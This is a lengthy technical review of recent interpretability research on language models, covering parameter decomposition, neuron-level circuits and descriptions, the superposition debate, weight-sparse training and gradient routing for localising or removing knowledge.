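That comparison favours VPD because VPD is trained to match the model's final predictions, whereas transcoders are normally trained to match the output of each MLP block. When the researchers trained the transcoders on the final predictions too, VPD no longer did better overall. The best transcoders with 16 active features per layer raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

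However, these transcoders did well only under the conditions they were trained for. Some were trained on the original model's activations, and others on activations already distorted by earlier transcoders. Swapping these conditions increased the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 for the first group and by 1.6 to 2.2 for the second. The transcoders seem to have partly learned to compensate for one another's errors. VPD's loss increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in both conditions, and also when only one MLP block was replaced at a time.

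VPD's stability is some evidence that its parts describe what the MLP blocks do. But its training included a wide range of partial removals, some much like those in the test, so the comparison is still not quite even.

### Rewriting an emoticon

If a part is a real unit of the model, changing it should have a predictable effect. The researchers tried to make the model end every emoticon with "o", as in the surprised face ":o". The colon has many other uses, so the edit had to depend on context. They chose a part from the MLP writing matrix of layer 2 that is active on the first character of emoticons and has little or no activity elsewhere, and replaced its writing vector *u*:

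W′ = W − (u + α · d) vᵀ

where *d* is the direction for "o" in the unembedding matrix, scaled to length one, and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because x · v is negative on emoticons, so the part ends up adding a positive multiple of *d*. The edit worked as intended.

For comparison, they trained LoRA add-ons for the same matrix, with a penalty for changing other predictions. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the 20 tokens on either side of the emoticon less than the manual edit did, but disturbed text in general more. With 947 examples, LoRA was better on both measures. The manual edit was the first one they tried, and they suggest that a better choice of direction could narrow the gap. They say they picked this task because the model had a few parts devoted to emoticons, so other edits may be harder.

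The LoRA training relied partly on the decomposition, because the researchers used the VPD part to find the training examples. For emoticons, a simple text search would probably have worked almost as well. VPD could have more of an advantage for behaviours that are hard to find examples of.

The edit supports only half of the claim about responsibility. Its success shows that the reading vector *v* picks out emoticons, but not what the original *u* contributed, because the edit discarded *u*.

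### How far the requirement holds

The decomposition meets VPD's central requirement only up to a point. The researchers gave the optimiser more and more steps to find a damaging combination of strengths for the supposedly unneeded parts, using the same combination on 128 texts:

| Optimisation steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
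| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that guessed uniformly among its 50,277 tokens would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8, so at 160 steps the altered model does far worse than guessing. A single combination causes this damage across 128 texts, so interference specific to one text is unlikely to explain all of the damage.

Nobody knows how much robustness is enough. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues propose that a decomposition should withstand the removals people are likely to make in practice when they study or edit a model. By that standard, a rare combination of removals that only an optimiser would find may not matter much. But combining explanations of many texts also depends on robustness, and they say it is unclear whether the current decomposition is robust enough for that. They expect that better methods could make it considerably more robust.

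Simplicity is another weak point, because there is no agreed way to measure it. VPD uses low rank and infrequent use as stand-ins, but a few parts can still combine in a complicated computation. An MLP's writing matrix reads its neurons' activations, and each activation can depend on many parts of the reading matrix at once. In a rough preliminary measurement, most strong interactions were within groups of related parts or involved a few parts that interact with almost everything. If that holds up, the computation may be manageable, but the researchers have not yet worked out how the parts combine.

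The approach also assumes that mechanisms combine by addition, but a model might share weights in other ways. If two mechanisms both rely on a single weight of 2, we can't give each its own part of size 2, because the total would be 4. If we gave each half, neither would work alone. A decomposition can handle this with one shared part that both need, but then neither mechanism has weights of its own. The query part that makes several heads attend to recent tokens may be an example. Shared parts can also be arbitrary. In the toy network with 100 functions, the writing matrix consisted of 50 parts that tend to be needed together, and a different 50 with the same sum would have worked just as well.

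The model has only 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, yet decomposing it took 400,000 training steps. Its behaviours are also simple. The researchers suggest that it has so many parts for brackets because closing them is one of the few tasks easy enough for a model this small.

### Decomposing only what one needs

Decomposing only the weights behind a chosen behaviour saves compute. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, July 2026) introduced a method for this that uses both target text, which shows the behaviour, and ordinary text. On the target text, the parts have to reproduce the model's output under adversarial removal, as in VPD. On ordinary text, the remainder Δ stays fully switched on and can do everything else, so the method doesn't have to split up weights that the target text never uses.

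The ordinary text is essential because activations on a narrow set of prompts cover only a few directions. Without it, a part's reading vector would be unconstrained along the others. When Vigouroux and Sharkey left the ordinary text out, the parts still reproduced the target outputs, but removing any of them heavily damaged the model's other outputs.

They tried the method on the same four-layer model, with CSS, the language for styling web pages, as the target. It took about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition and found 1,638 parts. A model made only of these parts had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other kind of text they tested. The model also uses many of these parts for other text, so deleting all of them would affect more than CSS. But some are highly specific, such as one that responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python.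 Removing parts like this made predictions worse on CSS and had almost no effect on other languages.

A second experiment targeted two common lines of Python code, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", in a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside the embeddings. The method found 248 parts, some of which mattered for only one of the two lines. Removing the parts specific to a line erased its completion, "np" or "pd", while the KL divergence on other text stayed below 0.01.

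They then swapped the writing vectors of the numpy and pandas parts, for one pair of parts in an attention block and one pair in an MLP block. They left the reading vectors unchanged and adjusted the sizes to match. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", even within longer pieces of code. Its predictions barely changed on most other tokens, including places where it predicts "np" or "pd" for other reasons.

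This is better evidence about the original weights than the emoticon edit, because the exchange reuses the model's own writing vectors. If the vector from the numpy part makes the model output "np" when "pandas" triggers it, that vector presumably promoted "np" before the exchange. Training also did not optimise for such exchanges, and the researchers tried only these two pairs.

The two lines are an easy case because they are short, fixed sequences. Vigouroux and Sharkey expect removing knowledge about the world to take more work, both in choosing the target text and in designing the edit. Redundancy could be a particular problem. If a model has two mechanisms for a fact and one is enough to reproduce the answer, the other may be left in the remainder. The model could then still give the same answer after someone deletes the identified parts.

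## Using the model's own neurons

Transcoders and parameter decomposition both require researchers to train something new before they can study a model, whereas neurons are already part of it. A neuron is a fixed set of reading and writing weights, so tracing an output to a neuron also traces it to particular weights, with no second model in between. Many researchers gave up on neurons because so many neurons seemed to have several meanings. In 2026, several groups returned to them with better tools and argued that the field had exaggerated the problem.

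### The weights of a gated neuron

Most recent language models use gated neurons, usually of a type called SwiGLU. Such a neuron has a gate vector *g* and a second reading vector *r*, which both read from the residual stream *x*, and a writing vector *w*. It computes

n = SiLU(x · g) × (x · r), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and adds n · w to the stream. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values between −0.28 and 0. The gate reading therefore mostly determines whether the neuron acts, and the other reading determines the sign:

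| Gate reading x · g | Other reading x · r | Activation n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

When the gate is open, the neuron adds or subtracts a multiple of *w*. Researchers call these two cases the neuron's poles and often describe them separately.

In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the three vectors has 4,096 entries, so a neuron has 12,288 of the model's 8 billion weights. Leaving aside the last normalisation, its direct effect on a token's logit is *n* times the dot product of *w* with the token's column of the unembedding matrix. If the dot product is 0.5, the neuron in the first row of the table adds 2.86 to the logit. Only *n* changes from prompt to prompt. Most neurons also act indirectly, through later layers, and researchers have to measure that effect.

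### A circuit for choosing between "is" and "are"

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B match a verb to its subject. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Harder sentences include a second noun, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how much each neuron affects the gap between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms. They kept the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit, set all the others to their average activation, and measured how much of the gap survived on 40 new pairs:

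faithfulness = (gap with the circuit − gap with no neurons) / (gap in the full model − gap with no neurons)

Here "no neurons" means every neuron is set to its average activation. They also ran the reverse test, averaging out only the circuit and checking that the gap disappeared. This test can reveal backup neurons outside the circuit, which would have preserved part of the gap. About 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests.

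Two hundred neurons have at most 2.5 million weights, or about 0.03% of the model. The figure may be lower because Arora and colleagues count the same neuron separately at each token position.

Autoencoder features did better than neurons in earlier comparisons, partly because the "neurons" were the entries of the MLP block's output vector. Those entries have no special meaning, because one could rotate the residual stream without changing the model. Using the activations *n* instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Neurons still did somewhat worse than autoencoder features when scored with integrated gradients, but they matched the features when scored with RelP, which needs one backward pass instead of ten.

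RelP multiplies each activation by a gradient, after freezing the attention patterns, the normalisation and the curved part of SiLU. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities. In the first row of the table, the activation is 0.953 × 3 × 2, where 0.953 is the frozen part. Without halving, the gate reading and the other reading would each get a credit of 5.72, which adds up to twice the activation. Halving gives each 2.86. The researchers tested the circuits in the original model, so the freezing affects only the scores.

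They also repeated a case that Lindsey and colleagues had studied with a cross-layer transcoder, in which a model is given a city and names the capital of its state. Small sets of neurons represented intermediate steps, such as going from the city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the answer.

The circuit for verbs does less than its scores might suggest. The scores measure the gap between "are" and "is", which leaves out anything the two words share, such as the fact that a verb should come next. The average activations of the other neurons can supply that information, and the attention heads keep running normally. So the 200 neurons determine which of the two forms the model favors, while the rest of the model still does much of the computation. Setting all the other neurons to their averages at once could also hide pairs of neurons that normally cancel each other out, a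 problem that Bushnaq and colleagues found in their smallest circuits.

### Testing descriptions of neurons

Explaining an output also requires knowing what the neurons do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They first removed the weakest 92.2% of its expert neurons' activations, chosen anew on each forward pass, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. A loss of 2 nats, for example, would rise to about 2.06.

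They then grouped each neuron's activations into modes, based on which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output. Two texts about different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. Most neurons had a single mode or one that produced the vast majority of their causal effect. Exceptions include a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several meanings.

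AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. The researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A language model used a description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- A simulation based on the description predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. It repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most that such a repair could achieve.
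- Using the descriptions, a model wrote texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because a random passage is unlikely to have anything to do with Colorado. Passages that almost fit the description would be a harder test. The new texts are better evidence, since a description that only listed things often found near the real trigger would probably not produce record activations.

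All of these results depend on the texts the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) would like to see the same tests on nonsense, jailbreaks, system prompts, strings that make models malfunction, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. That seems fair, since a description that holds only on ordinary text would reveal little of the behaviour that ordinary tests miss.

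### What neurons write, and how facts use them

A neuron that responds to unrelated texts may still do the same thing on all of them. Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on text about a password-cracking tool and on text about the Gospels. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that the neuron promotes "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on the texts that activate the neuron did not mention the name. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its writing vector.

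Shone and Dunlap read what a neuron writes with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It multiplies *w* by an average Jacobian, which approximates how the later layers usually transform a small change in the stream, and then by the unembedding matrix. Using the unembedding matrix alone would ignore those layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients to the average and make the readings less reliable. The average can also miss an effect that occurs only in unusual contexts.

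A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If so, one can often interpret a writing vector once, without a new dictionary for every layer.

The 1% figure applies only to single moments, so a neuron could still serve different purposes on different inputs. Even a neuron with one clear meaning can be hard to edit selectively. Changing the writing vector of the "John" neuron to correct an answer about the password tool would also affect answers about the Gospel.

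Facts raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Researchers can therefore follow how the model recalls the fact, even though no single neuron stores it. Erasing the fact is harder, because the neurons involved presumably help with other facts too.

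Reading neurons can help check whether an erasure worked. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests this on public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and comparing neurons helped show how. A similar comparison between fine-tuned models and their originals helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. In other tests, neurons the researchers selected by meaning usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but generally better than searches for keywords or similar text. Adding these neurons' writing vectors to the stream steered models about as well as trained methods did.

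### Reading a neuron without running the model

The methods described so far need text, which limits them to behaviour that the text brings out. In April, *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduced ROTATE, which works on the weights alone. It is based on the assumption that many neurons mix several concepts, and is designed to separate them.

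It starts by multiplying a neuron's weight vector *w* by the unembedding matrix U, which gives one number per token. If the neuron represents a single concept, a few tokens should get extreme values and the rest should be close to average. Kurtosis measures this:

kurtosis = average of (z − mean)⁴ / (average of (z − mean)²)²

where *z* runs over the tokens' values. In a vocabulary of 100 tokens, a vector that affects one token and no others has a kurtosis of about 98. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and a vector that raises half the tokens and lowers the other half by the same amount has a kurtosis of 1.

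As a check, Avrahamy and colleagues looked at neurons that earlier researchers had identified as representing one concept. The typical such neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in one 7-billion-parameter model, and 95% in another.

ROTATE then rotates *w* into a nearby vector *v* with a higher kurtosis, by minimising

loss = −λ · log(1 + kurtosis of vU) + 1 − cosine(v, w)

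The cosine term keeps *v* from drifting towards a striking direction that has little to do with the neuron. After finding one such vector, called a vocabulary channel, the method masks the tokens that stand out most and searches again. The researchers repeated this 50 times for each weight vector, on 100 random neurons from each of four layers in two models.

Each channel of a gate vector was tested on texts written by a language model, some matching the channel's description and some not. The channel passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more. Between 46% and 71% of ROTATE's channels passed, depending on the layer, compared with 33–49% for the autoencoder features most similar to the neuron's weights and 17–25% for a random baseline. Descriptions of whole neurons based on the channels won two to three times as many head-to-head comparisons as descriptions based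 on activations.

The search needs no text, but Avrahamy and colleagues described each channel using both its top tokens and passages that activate it. Descriptions based only on the weights might be worse. The method also looks for concepts that show up as small sets of tokens, so it suits some layers better than others, and the researchers chose layers where the weights align well with the vocabulary. The number of channels, 50, is a setting of the method and doesn't measure how many meanings the neuron has.

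ROTATE's starting point seems to conflict with the finding that most neurons have one main role. Both could be right, since a vector with thousands of entries can contain traces of many concepts even if only one makes much difference when the model runs.

### Did researchers misread superposition?

The broadest case for neurons came from Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire who had helped write *Zoom In*, which introduced the famous neuron that responds to both cats and cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that he and much of the field had misread the early evidence for superposition.

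Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an old image classifier with hardly any interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with more modern architectural features but the same size and training data, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. On the usual account of superposition, a network with too few neurons would use the same neuron for unrelated things.

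He also rejects the original example of superposition, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination, and nobody has published a second circuit of this kind. He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gains new meanings that build on its old ones during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

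For language models, Cammarata gives a rough estimate from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. About 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In a 2023 project he started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. He warns that the new figure depends on what counts as a single job and on how many weak activations one includes. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

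The experiments with InceptionV1 are good evidence that a shortage of neurons was not the main reason for its messy last layer, since the number of neurons stayed the same. They are weaker evidence about superposition in general, because superposition is different from neurons having several meanings, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Two features stored at 45 degrees to two neurons would make both neurons respond to both features, even though there is plenty of room for both features. Clean neurons in the MLP blocks also would not rule out superposition in the residual stream.

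Several researchers think the essay goes too far. In *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford calls it little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the state of interpretability. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), Nanda also thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far.

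There is no agreed way to measure what percentage of a model people understand, so Hilton's figure is hard to compare with Cammarata's 90%. The two figures also concern different things, since someone could label every neuron correctly and still not know how a few hundred thousand of them combine to produce an answer.

### How many neurons a prediction needs

The number of neurons involved in a prediction is easier to measure. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the removal test of Tigges and colleagues on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and asked how many neurons a model had to keep active on each token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

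| Model family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The number matters more than the share to someone trying to explain a prediction.

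The result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also looks less sparse once one counts every active neuron. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected experts, but they left intact a shared expert that processes every token. Counting the shared expert, they kept about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked the neurons in the shared and selected experts together, the model needed 12% of them.

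The router, which assigns tokens to experts, may account for some of the apparent clarity of expert neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective on the tokens they received, but sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. This may not apply to the model Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

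These counts are compatible with the 200-neuron circuit for verb agreement, because that circuit only has to preserve the gap between two verb forms in simple sentences, while the removal test requires preserving nearly all of a model's predictions on ordinary text. The counts could also be too high, because the most active neurons are not always the ones that affect the output most.

### Superposition only in the residual stream

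Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between Cammarata's and the traditional one. Linsefors expects a well-trained model that is short of space to compress information in the residual stream, much as the theory of superposition describes, but not in its MLP neurons. The stream needs compression more because it carries the output of many layers in far fewer dimensions. Superposition in both places would create too much interference, and the machinery to correct the errors would probably take up more space than it saved.

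Linsefors also points out that VPD found fewer active parts in the MLP matrices than there are MLP neurons. The decomposed model has 12,288 neurons, and VPD used only about 10,000 parts for its MLP and attention matrices together. This is suggestive, but VPD's training rewards using few parts, and keeping only the needed ones made the model's predictions considerably worse. VPD might therefore have missed some parts that shared neurons.

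One objection is that large models seem to know more facts than they have neurons. Combinations of neurons could explain this without superposition. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five neurons out of 1,000, so a model could identify a great many facts even if each neuron had only one meaning. This is consistent with Shone and Dunlap's finding that facts depend on many related neurons.

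Other researchers still hold the older view. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from August 2026, describes neurons as contributing to several features in ways that depend on the context. Even if Linsefors is right, the virtual weights between neurons would be hard to read, because the connections still pass through the crowded residual stream. Two neurons with clear meanings could have a large virtual weight between them that never does anything useful, like the one from "IN" to "utions".

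### What neurons leave out

Attention blocks have no neurons. To choose "have" after "The secretaries near the cars", a model has to move information about "secretaries" to the last position. A circuit of MLP neurons can show what the model does with this information, but not which query, key, value and output weights moved it there. RelP also holds the attention patterns fixed, so its scores leave out a neuron's effect on which positions a head attends to.

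Weak activations are another gap. Tigges and colleagues found that descriptions work best where a neuron is strongly active, and that strong activations have most of the effect. But the 2.9% rise in loss is an average, so the model could still do worse on rare facts or skills. They also describe restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, presumably cases like the last row of the first table, where two negative readings produce a small positive activation. If so, some activations that look most like noise matter for reasoning.

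It is also unclear how much of a model's behaviour depends on neurons acting as a group, as Cammarata acknowledges. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, principal components (the main directions in which activations vary) gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons. Each component combines many neurons, so one that is easy to interpret can still involve many weights. AlexNet is also much older than the models Cammarata considers clean, and the result may not hold for current language models.

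## Training models so that their weights can be read

Ordinary training rewards good predictions but not readable weights, so some researchers have changed how they train models. They either hold nearly all the weights at zero, so that few connections are left to explain, or decide in advance which weights will store a certain kind of knowledge.

### Holding most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They reduced the number of entries kept over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. The optimiser still computes an update for every weight, so a weight set to zero can become nonzero again if an update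 makes it large enough.

A neuron in such a model reads from and writes to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many dimensions. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes this as a straightforward way to rule out interference weights. That may be too strong, because Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread across several nodes in the more complex tasks, though much less than in dense models (ordinary models, in which few weights are zero).

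To measure how readable the models were, they wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. They looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. A node in these circuits is a neuron or a single channel that a block reads or writes, and an edge is one of the model's nonzero weights.

The search, called pruning, gives every node a trainable score. Nodes with a positive score stay, and the others are frozen at their average activation over the training text. Training adjusts the scores to minimise

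task loss + k × number of nodes kept

where *k* sets the price of a node. The target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. At any given task loss, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model that predicts ordinary text equally well. Removing a circuit's nodes from the intact sparse model also severely damaged its performance on the task.

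### Closing a string

The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps:

1. At the opening quote, two neurons in the first MLP block write two signals to the residual stream. The "detector" signal is positive for both kinds of quote. The "type" signal is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so it attends to the opening quote and copies the type to the end of the text, where it promotes the matching closing quote.

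An example with invented numbers shows what each weight contributes. Suppose the opening quote gets an attention score of 6 and ten other tokens get 0. Softmax then gives the quote about 98% of the attention. If the type signal is +1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs +0.98 or −0.98. If the weight from the detector to the key were zero, attention would spread evenly over all 11 tokens and the output would shrink to +0.09 or −0.09. Reversing the sign of the weight from the type to the value would make the model choose the wrong quote.

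The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses only nine of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that one could find such a circuit without knowing the task in advance. They are less hopeful about a circuit for nested brackets, whose six channels have 283 edges.

### Circuits that the model doesn't use

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks, but the advantage was smaller and less consistent on the third. The circuits also looked easy to interpret.

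However, pruning also found a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. This circuit reached more than 95% accuracy with about 30 nodes, while the sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes for similar performance. Learning the nonsense rule would not have helped the model in training, so pruning apparently assembled a new mechanism from the model's parts.

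In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori pruned the model on sentences whose two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed with a shortcut, choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong. Those circuits were using the shortcut, which the full model could not have been relying on.

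Drori replaced the removed activations with zeros instead of averages, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Normalisation also helped small circuits by scaling up their weak outputs. Drori blames these problems on the pruning method, not on sparse training, which seems right. A sparse model still has few nonzero weights, and they are still the model's own. But the 16-fold figure depends on pruning, and nobody has yet shown that it holds under a stricter search.

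### Describing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided circuits altogether. They asked on which inputs a single weight matters, across all the text a model normally sees. They sampled nonzero MLP weights from four models: Gao and colleagues' code model, Drori's sparse story model, a dense version of the same model, and Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model. The test has three steps:

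1. Set the weight to zero and find the token positions where the predictions change most, which together account for 90% of the total KL divergence.
2. Show these positions to a language model, which writes up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. One rule was that the current token is "import" or "from".
3. Score each rule by restoring the weight at some positions and leaving it at zero at the others.

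If ΔL is the rise in loss from removing the weight everywhere, the scores are

recovery = 1 − (rise in loss with the weight restored only where the rule holds) / ΔL

inverse = 1 − (rise in loss with the weight restored only where the rule does not hold) / ΔL

A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. Its overall score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, and a weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75. A rule must hold at no more than half of all positions, because otherwise a rule that held at every position would get a perfect score.

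Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only where the rule holds leaves a rise of 0.0001, so the recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else instead leaves a rise of 0.0008, so the inverse is 0.2. The score is 0.8, and the weight passes. A rule that picked 40% of positions at random would score about 0.4.

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed on one new sample | Passed the strict test |
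|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The strict test uses ten new samples of text. The average score has to pass and be reliably higher than expected for a weight with no valid rule. All the percentages exclude weights held at zero.

The abstract gives a higher range, with 12–31% of weights having a single short description. This range lies between the two sparse models' strict results and their results on one new sample. A conference abstract for the same research, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports the results on one new sample, which are 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. The strict figures are the safest to use because they depend least on which text the researchers sampled.

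The two story models make the fairest comparison, since they share an architecture and differ in sparsity. Even so, part of the gap between them may come from effect size. Few weights in the dense models change the loss by more than 0.0001, and such a small effect is hard to describe even if the weight has only one function. The choice of language model also changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

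The rules can refer only to nearby tokens, so a weight with a more abstract role fails. One weight in the quote circuit scored −0.98 when rules could refer only to the current token, because it is impossible to tell from a quote mark alone whether it opens or closes a string. With rules that could look back as many as eight tokens, the weight scored 0.83. The pass rates therefore probably underestimate how many weights have one describable role.

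Describing weights can also capture detail that describing the whole neuron misses. One neuron in the code model fires mainly on numbers. Its nine nonzero input weights have separate rules, including rules for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

But the test shows only when a weight matters, not what it does. In Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's example, the rule about "import" and "from" recovered the weight's whole effect on the loss. The rule predicts where removing the weight would change the output, but not which next words would become more or less likely, or which other weights are involved.

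### Choosing where knowledge goes

In ordinary training, each example can adjust weights throughout the model. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking some of these adjustments, so that chosen examples train only chosen weights. At a unit with activation *a*, the method passes on

m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as *a* but sends no gradient backward. The sum always equals *a*, so the model's output doesn't change. During the backward pass, however, the gradient through the unit is multiplied by the mask *m*. With m = 0, the example can't adjust the weights behind the unit by that route.

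To make knowledge removable, Cloud and colleagues added neurons, routed the unwanted topic to them during training, and deleted those neurons afterwards. They also tried routing to existing neurons. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers.

Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 nats on a set of biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text, so the neurons were evidently important for general text too. The researchers then briefly trained the model on ordinary text to repair it, and on two biology examples to test whether the knowledge would return. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.18 nats above its original level on biology, but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text. The knowledge was more localised than the deletion alone suggested, although this result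 depends on the repair.

The rise on biology was almost as large, 0.17, when they left out the 20 routed tokens. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once the chosen neurons represent something useful, they also help predict related, unlabelled text. That leaves less error to correct, so other weights are less likely to learn the same thing. In another model, they routed the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream, and that dimension also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

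### Removing Spanish and biology

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, introduced a variant called selective gradient masking. In every layer it reserves one attention head and 64 MLP neurons for the target topic, and it treats three kinds of training text differently:

| Training text | Change to training | Weights it can adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target topic | Set the gradients of all other weights to zero | Reserved weights only |
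| Labelled as other text | Set the reserved weights to zero while the model runs | All other weights only |
| Unlabelled | None | All |

The model trains on some ordinary text with the reserved weights switched off, so it has to learn to work without them. Deleting them later should therefore do less damage than in the virology experiment, where every neuron stayed in use throughout training.

The researchers first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They deliberately left some of the Spanish text unlabelled and measured how much the model learned from it outside the reserved weights:

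leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the same Spanish loss / unlabelled Spanish tokens

One run included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The ratio of these two numbers, called the leakage, is about 0.007. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. If developers instead discarded the labelled Spanish, the leakage would be 1, because the model would learn normally from the unlabelled Spanish.

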